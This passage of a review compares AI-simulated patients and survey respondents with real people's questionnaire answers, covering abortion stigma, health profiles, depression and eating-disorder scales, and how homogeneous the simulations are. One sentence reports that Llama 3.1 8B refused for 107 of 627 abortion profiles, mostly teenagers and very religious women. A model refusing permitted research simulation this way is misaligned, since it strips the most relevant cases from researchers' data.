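The most detailed care history appears in a study of abortion, *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026). It had models complete a 20-question scale for 627 women described in prompts. The scale measures worries about other people's judgment, isolation, self-judgment, and how strongly a woman thinks her community condemns abortion. Each profile gave age, race, education, religion, religiosity, previous births, abortions and miscarriages, and the time since the abortion. The human results came from 627 patients of Planned Parenthood, a network of American reproductive health clinics, in 2011. The profiles matched how common each attribute was among these patients, but not which attributes occurred together.

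The researchers queried six models and dropped Gemma 3 4B from the main analysis because its answers were inconsistent on one scale and almost identical across profiles on another. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they also ran the questionnaire without a profile. They report both the change the profile produced and the distance from the patients' averages, so subtraction gives the error in each condition. The table shows this error as a share of each scale's maximum, averaged over the four scales.

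| Model | Error without a profile | Error with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12% | 12% |

The profile brought 16 of the 20 averages closer to the patients' answers, moved three further away and left one unchanged. This benefit is clearer than in most of the opinion surveys. The care history may explain it, since the profile stated how many abortions the woman had had, while the other prompt said only that she was answering a survey about abortion. But the profile also added demographic attributes. In the experiments with shuffled profiles, another person's details improved population averages about as much as the respondent's own, so a better average doesn't show that a model interpreted a particular history correctly.

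The differences between groups are a stricter test. For each model, Sharma and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant, then compared the direction of each effect with the published result for patients. The directions agreed in 321 of 530 comparisons, or 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparisons overlap because one of the five outcomes is the total of the four scales. Only 23 of the 110 effects in the patient data were statistically significant, so many of the patient results that the models failed to match may be due to chance.

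Sorting the coefficients in the paper's appendix by type of attribute shows which types the agreement came from. The counts are approximate because the tables round some coefficients to zero.

| Attributes | Directions that agree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Religion and religiosity | 116–119 of 150 | about 78% |
| Age, race and education | about 140 of 255 | about 55% |
| Previous births and time since the abortion | 62–64 of 125 | about 50% |

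The models did no better than chance on the effects of reproductive history, but this is a weak test because only one of those effects was significant in the patient data. In that case, women who had given birth before scored 0.24 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of worries about judgment. All five models got the direction right but understated the difference, at only 0.04 to 0.09 points.

Both Llama models exaggerated how much patients' worry differed with time since their abortion. Patients whose abortion was at least ten years ago worried about as much as those whose abortion was within the past year (a difference of +0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.28). The difference was −0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.53 for the 70B version. For GPT-5.4 it was −0.10, which is within the human interval.

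Missing information in a profile could affect the simulated answers even more than the information provided. For the 31% of profiles with no date for the abortion, the prompt stated "Information not disclosed". Llama 3.1 8B scored these women 1.10 points higher on isolation, on a scale with a maximum of 3.5, while the difference among patients was 0.10. The model may have treated the missing date as a sign of secrecy. Real medical records have many missing entries, so the wording for unknown dates needs to be tested as much as that for known dates.

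There are no human coefficients for previous abortions or miscarriages, so the study cannot show which of the models' conflicting results, if any, is right. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers, simulated women with two or more previous abortions worried 0.40 points more than those with one, while in GPT-5.4's they worried slightly less. A previous miscarriage lowered isolation by 0.59 points in Llama's answers and left it unchanged in GPT-5.4's.

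The models could report a persona's history accurately and still draw the wrong conclusions from it, so failure to take in the profile does not explain these errors. When researchers asked the models to pick the persona's details from a scrambled list of possible values, the models chose correctly 96.5 to 99.5% of the time. For previous abortions, the lowest score was 98.6%.

The models also reversed a difference by race. Black patients worried 0.40 points less about judgment than White patients, but all five models simulated Black women as worrying more, and the difference was significant in four. When the researchers removed the description "thoughtful, emotionally aware woman" from the prompt, four models still simulated Black women as worrying more, three of them significantly. The patients answered in 2011, before the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022,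 so some of the differences may have changed since, but that would not explain why the models all reversed the same one.

The simulated women were also too alike. In the patient survey, 36% of women said they had "never" withheld information about the abortion from someone close to them. None of the models' roughly 9,400 responses was "never", even though the profiles varied in births, miscarriages and years since the abortion. Llama 3.1 70B produced "more than once" 97% of the time. Some of this uniformity comes from the low temperature of 0.1 that Sharma and colleagues used.

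Sensitive histories also led Llama 3.1 8B to refuse at least once for 107 of the 627 profiles, including 60% of those aged 15 to 18 and 43% of the very religious women. A researcher who discarded refusals would lose many of the patients for whom stigma may matter most.

Five experts in reproductive health reviewed the patterns and regarded reproductive history mainly as a guide to what to ask next. One noted that repeated abortions might prompt a clinician to ask about violence from a partner, but would not establish that it had happened. The models could not ask, so they inferred a feeling directly from the history.

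### Health profiles alongside a person's own words

Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025) tested broader health profiles in *PersonaTwin*, using data from more than 8,500 people. The profiles covered demographics, psychological traits such as anxiety and trust, and behaviour such as exercise, diet and taking medicines as prescribed. The models wrote short answers to four open questions about medical knowledge, anxiety at the doctor's office, trust in doctors and the ability to understand health information.

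The researchers scored how similar in meaning each simulated text was to the person's real answer, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They also trained a small language model on the simulated texts to make predictions about the respondents. The table gives the average similarity over the four questions, using one of the paper's three measures, and the correlation between the predictions and the true values. Training the model on the real answers instead gave a correlation of 0.41.

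| Information in the prompt | Similarity: GPT-4o | Similarity: Llama 3 70B | Correlation: GPT-4o | Correlation: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.523 | 0.493 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Profile | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Profile and answers to the other three questions | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| All four answers, no profile | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Profile and all four answers | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

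The profile alone made GPT-4o's texts slightly less similar to the real ones and Llama's slightly more similar. The correlations show that the profile carried some information about individuals, but their own answers to related questions contributed more. This is a weak result, because the psychological part of the profile covers anxiety and trust, which are the subjects of two of the questions. Even with the correct answer in the prompt, the similarity scores reached only about 0.57.

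The experiment has no condition that includes the three other answers without the profile, so it cannot show what the profile adds to them. It also does not test demographics, psychological traits and health behaviour separately, so any benefit from the profile could come from any of the three. Health behaviour is only loosely related to a record of past treatment.

The two conditions with all four answers differ only in the profile, and comparing them suggests that the profile exaggerated differences between groups. The researchers calculated a ratio for how evenly favourable predictions fell across income groups, with 1 meaning equal rates. It was 0.94 for models trained on people's real texts. Without the profile, it was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Llama, and adding the profile lowered it to 0.87 and 0.84. For education, the ratio was 0.89 for the real texts, and adding the profile lowered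 it from 0.92 to 0.84 for GPT-4o and from 0.87 to 0.82 for Llama. The paper gives no margins of error for these ratios, but all four fell and ended up below the corresponding value for real texts.

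## Clinicians' ratings against symptom-by-symptom comparison

Developers of simulated patients for interview practice rarely have a patient survey to check them against, so they usually ask clinicians to talk to the simulated patients and rate how convincing they are. The ratings tend to be good. But studies that compare simulated patients with real people symptom by symptom find that the simulated patients are too similar to one another and have nearly every symptom the textbook lists.

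### What clinicians' ratings measure

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested how much a detailed profile improves on a raw case record. GPT-5.6 Terra played two simulated patients for each of 30 psychiatric cases. For one, it received the raw record and an instruction to play the patient. For the other, it received a structured profile with a life story, personality traits, social background and a list of facts, each marked with how readily the patient should reveal it. Two psychology experts each interviewed one version of every case without knowing which version it was.

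| | Raw case record | Structured profile |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with any flagged error | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Patient revealed too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Artificial way of speaking | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Facts the case did not support | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Expert's first diagnosis matched the case | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Overall authenticity (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 4.50 |

The profile mostly improved how the patients talked and what they volunteered, since unsupported facts were already rare. The study doesn't show which part of the profile helped. The evidence is weaker for diagnosis than for errors. Diagnosis improved in five cases and worsened in none. If the two versions were equally easy to diagnose, all five changes would favour the structured profile one time in 32. The model that wrote the profiles also had access to the diagnosis, so it could add experiences that made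 the patients more typical and easier to diagnose. The researchers devised the rating form for this study and have not validated it.

Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, built 170 profiles from the records of real emergency patients, each with 24 items, including demographics and medical history. They combined these with 37 personas that varied in personality, command of English, memory for their medical history and confusion. Four clinicians held 108 conversations with the simulated patients and rated them 3.89 out of 4 on average. But the clinicians had read a description of the persona beforehand, and most of the rating questions were about whether the patient matched it. A simulated patient told to be distrustful scores well on these by acting distrustful, whether or not real distrustful patients talk that way. One question was about realism, but the clinicians judged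 it against what they would expect from a real emergency patient.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which care history plays a larger part. Its 60 profiles are based on the health records of Americans with major depression. Each contains age, gender and about eight clinical facts, such as a diagnosis, a medicine or earlier individual psychotherapy. A simulated patient with limited health literacy might describe the psychotherapy as having "talked to someone". Claude Opus 4.6 rated 96.6% of 8,210 medical statements as accurate.

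A statement counts as accurate here if it agrees with the profile. A simulated patient can therefore mention earlier psychotherapy correctly even if including that history doesn't make the patient's symptoms any more like those of people who have had psychotherapy. Shawon and colleagues did not compare the conversations with those of real patients.

They tested their raters, a nurse and a person with a psychology degree, by planting 292 errors, such as a borderline reading in place of high blood pressure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two raters' agreement was 0.73 overall but 0.30 on the planted errors. The published scores imply that at least one of them accepted the wrong fact about a third of the time. The AI judge agreed with the human raters even less on these errors (0.24), so the 96.6% may be somewhat too high.

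An expert can notice that a simulated patient sounds like a doctor, contradicts the record or reveals a trauma in the first sentence. Ratings are a good way to find these faults, which matter in training. But like Keough's check of single responses, ratings of single conversations can't show whether the patients are too alike. The expert may also share the model's stereotype of a typical patient. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes a similar distinction for surveys, between simulated respondents who seem realistic and those whose answers show the same patterns as real answers to the questionnaire. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of simulated depression patients commonly use a language model in place of the clinician, but this doesn't remove either problem.

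### Realistic accounts with the wrong scores

A simulated patient can convince a clinician and still have much more severe symptoms than the real patient. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave six models the published case descriptions of five women with eating disorders. Each model played the patient, first describing everyday situations and then completing the EDE-Q, an eating disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. The prompts left out the women's real scores.

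| Case | Real score | Simulated scores, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 4.91–5.68 |
| Anorexia with bingeing and purging | 4.30 | 4.86–5.97 |
| Binge eating with night eating | 3.60 | 4.52–5.76 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 3.98–5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08–5.37 |

The models rated the most severe case fairly accurately but overstated the severity of the mildest by up to 2.7 points. Yet a clinical psychologist on the research team found the simulated patients' accounts realistic. The exaggeration was already in those accounts, because models that read them without seeing the case description gave an average score of 5.15, almost the same as the 5.20 the simulated patients had given themselves.

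Most of the error came from questions about feelings. Average scores for restricting food ranged from 3.44 to 5.42 across the five cases, so the models used the details about eating in the descriptions. Scores for concern about body shape stayed between 5.32 and 5.65, as though any eating disorder brought the greatest possible distress about one's body. The models could give low scores, since a healthy persona scored close to zero.

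A longer history made almost no difference to the scores. The full description included the course of the illness, family background and trauma, while the shortest gave only the diagnosis, age, gender, body mass index and how often the patient binged, purged or exercised. The amount of detail explained 1% of the variance in scores, the case explained 14%, and the choice of model explained 49%. Because the 1% is an average effect, extra detail could still have helped in one case and done harm in another.

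There are also only five cases, and each real score comes from a single questionnaire. Haase and colleagues did not have people play the same patients, so they could not tell whether human actors would exaggerate too.

### Why the totals have to match

Simulated depression scores are often too high, as the comparison with national data showed. Someone with 25 of the 27 points on the PHQ-9 must have nearly every symptom, so simulated patients with inflated totals would have more symptoms than real people, even if the model combined those symptoms realistically. *The Average Patient* removes this effect by comparing simulated patients with real people who have the same total score, or nearly the same on long questionnaires.

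Equal totals still leave plenty of room for differences. Two people can both score 15 on the PHQ-9 in these ways:

- Person A: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0
- Person B: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1

Person A has five symptoms nearly every day and none of the others, while person B has all nine to a lesser degree. The differences between their answers add up to a distance of 10 points. The study's measure of diversity is the average distance between two randomly chosen people with the same total score.

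The researchers had 17 models complete questionnaires on depression, anxiety, trauma and other conditions. The main prompt was a single line naming a condition and its severity, such as moderately severe depression. The human answers came from eight samples, including 41,714 American adults who completed the PHQ-9 in NHANES.

### The information budget

Simulated patients can differ only because their profiles differ or because the model answers the same profile differently by chance. *The Average Patient* expresses this as a limit on entropy (H), which measures variety in bits. A choice among four equally likely answers has 2 bits of entropy, and an answer that is certain has none.

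H(answers) ≤ I(profile; answers) + Σₖ H(answer k | profile)

The first term on the right is the information the profile contributes to the answers, which can't exceed the information in the profile. A profile that names one of four severities provides at most 2 bits, while one drawn from 400 different client descriptions could provide up to 8.6 (log₂ 400). The second term adds up the randomness left in each answer once the profile is fixed.

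On the PHQ-9, that randomness averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits among real people with the same totals. Over nine questions, the models' averages correspond to at most 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers for one severity label, and the real people's to at most about 1,300 to 12,500. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated them from only 50 questionnaires per severity level.

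### The average-patient hypothesis

The budget limits variety but does not predict the answers. To predict them, the study proposes that a model given only a condition and a severity answers every question at the level typical of that condition and severity. Every question on the PHQ-9 concerns a core symptom of depression, so the model should answer all nine at the same level: 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe.

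| Severity in the prompt | Predicted total | Official range | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9 × 1 = 9 | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 9 × 2 = 18 | 10–14 | 17 |
| Severe | 9 × 3 = 27 | 20–27 | 25 |

If a model gave the typical answer at least 95% of the time on every question, at least 55% (1 − 9 × 0.05) of its totals would equal the prediction, and at most 5% of its answers could be "not at all".

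Models follow the hypothesis only roughly. In ten models that reported their answer probabilities, the predicted level was the most likely answer on 63 to 85% of questions, compared with 48 to 56% for real people with the same totals. The hypothesis also predicts lower totals for mild depression than the models gave. This might be partly because models take "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually goes with a score of at least 10. But two models still had median totals of 12 and 13 when they received only a description of mildly disrupted daily life, with no mention of depression.

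### Real and simulated people with the same total

The table compares PHQ-9 answers at total scores from 15 to 24. Each model has a different mix of total scores, and the figures for real people are given as ranges because they are matched to each mix.

| | Real people | 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at all" answers | 10–15% | 0–4.5% |
| Has all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts | 47–60% | 99–100% |
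| Average distance between two people | 7.0–8.0 points | 0.8–2.4 points |

Across the questionnaires, real people were 1.5 to 11 times more varied than simulated patients with the same total scores. But the models didn't tick everything on every questionnaire. On a list of physical complaints, they reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real people with the same totals. This fits the hypothesis, because people don't expect a typical patient with such complaints to faint.

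Most of the human samples came from the general population, but one sample suggests that people in treatment don't have more complete sets of symptoms. Among 2,359 older people in rural China who were entering a depression trial, 2.5% had all nine PHQ-9 symptoms, compared with 5.0% of the American survey participants with the same total scores.

Another possible explanation is that anyone who acts ill will overdo it. The researchers tested this with an existing study in which students completed a 20-question trauma questionnaire. Sixty-nine had really been injured, physically or psychologically, and 39 had been told to fake an injury to get lower tuition fees. The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals (95% interval: 0.75 to 1.03). For the models playing an injured student, the highest ratio was 0.37.

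People who invent an illness therefore seem to leave some symptoms out, much as real patients do. But the evidence comes from one small study, and the difference between fakers and models is less clear in a stricter comparison. When the researchers looked only at the range of totals most fakers had, and measured the shortfall in percentage points, only one model had a significantly larger shortfall than the fakers.

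### Symptoms that occur together

Matching the variety of real patients would not be enough, because symptoms also have to occur in the right combinations. Suppose half the patients in one group have poor sleep and fatigue, while the other half have low mood and loss of interest. In a second group, half have poor sleep and low mood, while the rest have fatigue and loss of interest. If each symptom counts for one point, everyone has a total of 2 and each symptom is equally common in both groups. The diversity is the same too, because it depends only on how often each answer occurs:

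D = Σₖ Σₐ,ᵦ |a − b| · Pₖ(a) · Pₖ(b)

Here Pₖ(a) is the share of people who give answer a to question k. A statistical classifier that weighs each answer separately can't tell these two groups apart either.

The researchers therefore measured which symptoms rose and fell together among people with the same total. Sleep problems tended to go with fatigue in real people (a correlation of 0.08) but not in the models (a median of −0.03). Adding random noise until the simulated patients were as varied as real ones made their combinations of symptoms less realistic, so extra randomness, such as a higher temperature, is unlikely to solve the problem.

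In *The Reliability Illusion in Synthetic Patients*, Shen and Han (2026) looked for a related fault. According to *The Average Patient*, they had four open models answer the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire at different severities, then compared the answers with national survey data. The simulated answers were highly consistent with one another, which researchers usually take as a sign of a reliable questionnaire. But a model that raises every answer when the prompt names a higher severity will automatically produce such consistency.

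At the same overall severity, the models' average answers to most PHQ-9 questions also differed from people's. A simulated total of 12 may therefore not describe the same state as a real total of 12. The method compares averages, so it can't detect whether the simulated answers lack variety. The study also covered only four models, all open.

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* applied the same kind of test to demographic labels. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude, answered a depression scale as people of different demographic groups. Some questions worked differently for simulated men and women, but not in the pattern found in human data. A gender label can therefore change answers about the wrong symptoms even when the gap in total scores is about right, as it was in the comparison with NHANES.

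### Which details change the answers

The researchers gave seven models several kinds of additional information to see whether a better prompt would help. The table shows medians. Diversity is given as a percentage of the diversity among real people with the same totals. Separability measures how well a classifier distinguishes simulated answers from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

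| Prompt | Diversity | Separability | Totals in the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% | 0.81 | 39% |
| One line and a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.84 | 48% |
| One line and a biography | 23% | 0.80 | 47% |
| A target total instead of the severity | 35% | 0.69 | 68% |
| Five real people's answer sheets | 48% | 0.68 | 83% |
| TalkDep personas | 41% | 0.86 | – |
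| CACTUS client forms | 39% | 0.88 | – |
| CACTUS forms and case formulation | 37% | 0.91 | – |

The biography gave a name, age, occupation and a source of stress, but no symptoms. It is the closest thing here to a demographic profile, and it made the answers slightly more varied but not noticeably harder to tell from real ones. The reminder that people differ added more variety, but the classifier became slightly better at telling the answers from real ones. Five real answer sheets helped most. Unlike a biography or a severity label, they showed the model how real people at that severity combine their symptoms.

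The last three rows use personas from existing simulators. TalkDep has 12 detailed patients, written with clinical psychologists. The CACTUS forms describe 400 counselling clients, including their current problem, history, relationships and coping. Both sets produced more varied answers than the one-line prompt, but the classifier recognised them more easily.

The question about suicidal thoughts accounts for much of this in the CACTUS results. At totals from 15 to 24, 42% of real people reported such thoughts. The models reported them too often with the one-line prompt (84 to 100% of cases) and too rarely with the CACTUS forms (0 to 20%). Without this question, median separability was almost the same for the CACTUS forms (0.82) and the one-line prompt (0.80). The case formulation, which adds a client's habitual negative thoughts, did not make the answers more varied or more realistic.

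Each TalkDep persona names four key symptoms and their severity, and the models almost always reported the ones that the PHQ-9 covers. In two of the three mildest cases, they reported unlisted symptoms less often than real people with the same total scores did, and in the third about as often (7 to 33% across the three cases, compared with 27 to 36% for real people). From moderate severity upwards, they reported unlisted symptoms about as often as real people or more often. The median model gave the three most depressed patients all or nearly all nine symptoms.

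For clinical history, this suggests that facts about symptoms are much more useful than facts about the person's life. "Sleeps badly but eats normally" indicates which answers the model should raise and which it should leave at zero, while "has had psychotherapy twice" mainly suggests that the person has been ill, so the model still has to infer the symptoms. This is an inference, because no prompt in the comparison added or removed treatment history alone, and the CACTUS forms mixed past history with everything else. Earlier questionnaire answers from a patient's record would be worth trying, although symptoms change and old answers could mislead.

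Neither larger models nor more reasoning removed the problem. Reasoning before answering raised the share of GPT-5-mini's totals in the stated range from 52% to 98% or more, but for totals from 15 to 24 the model still reported all nine symptoms about 90% of the time. None of the 52 combinations of model and settings reached more than 57% of the diversity of real answers. Newer models might do better, since the models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-5.6 Terra, which Mohammadi and colleagues used.

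### Interviews based on real symptoms

Simulated patients used for training have to hold a conversation, so the researchers also interviewed them with a fixed script about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. A language model then scored the transcripts. When the prompt specified only the severity of depression, at least 97.5% of each model's patients appeared to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts.

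Five models also received the symptoms of a real NHANES participant as private background and were told not to recite them. The average distance between two interviewed patients rose from 0.36–1.01 points to 3.30–4.91 points. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in the real profiles. Artificial profiles drawn from a statistical model of the survey worked about as well, which would help developers who cannot use real records.

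The patients made mild symptoms sound worse, which removed some variation. When a profile said that a symptom had occurred on "several days", the model scoring the transcripts rated it higher 91% of the time. Five graduate students who read 64 of the transcripts also rated it higher 75% of the time, so the patients' wording was partly responsible. The students had no clinical training, so clinicians might have read the mild symptoms differently.

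Patients who have every symptom are also poor test cases for software that assesses patients. With real profiles, the software in the study correctly judged whether a symptom was present or absent 96 to 98% of the time, while a program that always answered "present" would have been correct 81% of the time. With patients based only on a severity level, the two would have nearly the same accuracy.

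A trainee has the same problem, because a simulated patient who says yes to every question gives no practice in ruling anything out. Practising with simulated patients can still help with other skills. *The Average Patient* cites a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors in which working with simulated clients improved their measured skill.

The profiles that experts rated highly in Mohammadi and colleagues' study also began with real case records, so they may preserve more variation than a severity label does. To test this, researchers would need to give the simulated patients a standard questionnaire and compare their answers with those of real patients who have the same diagnoses and total scores.
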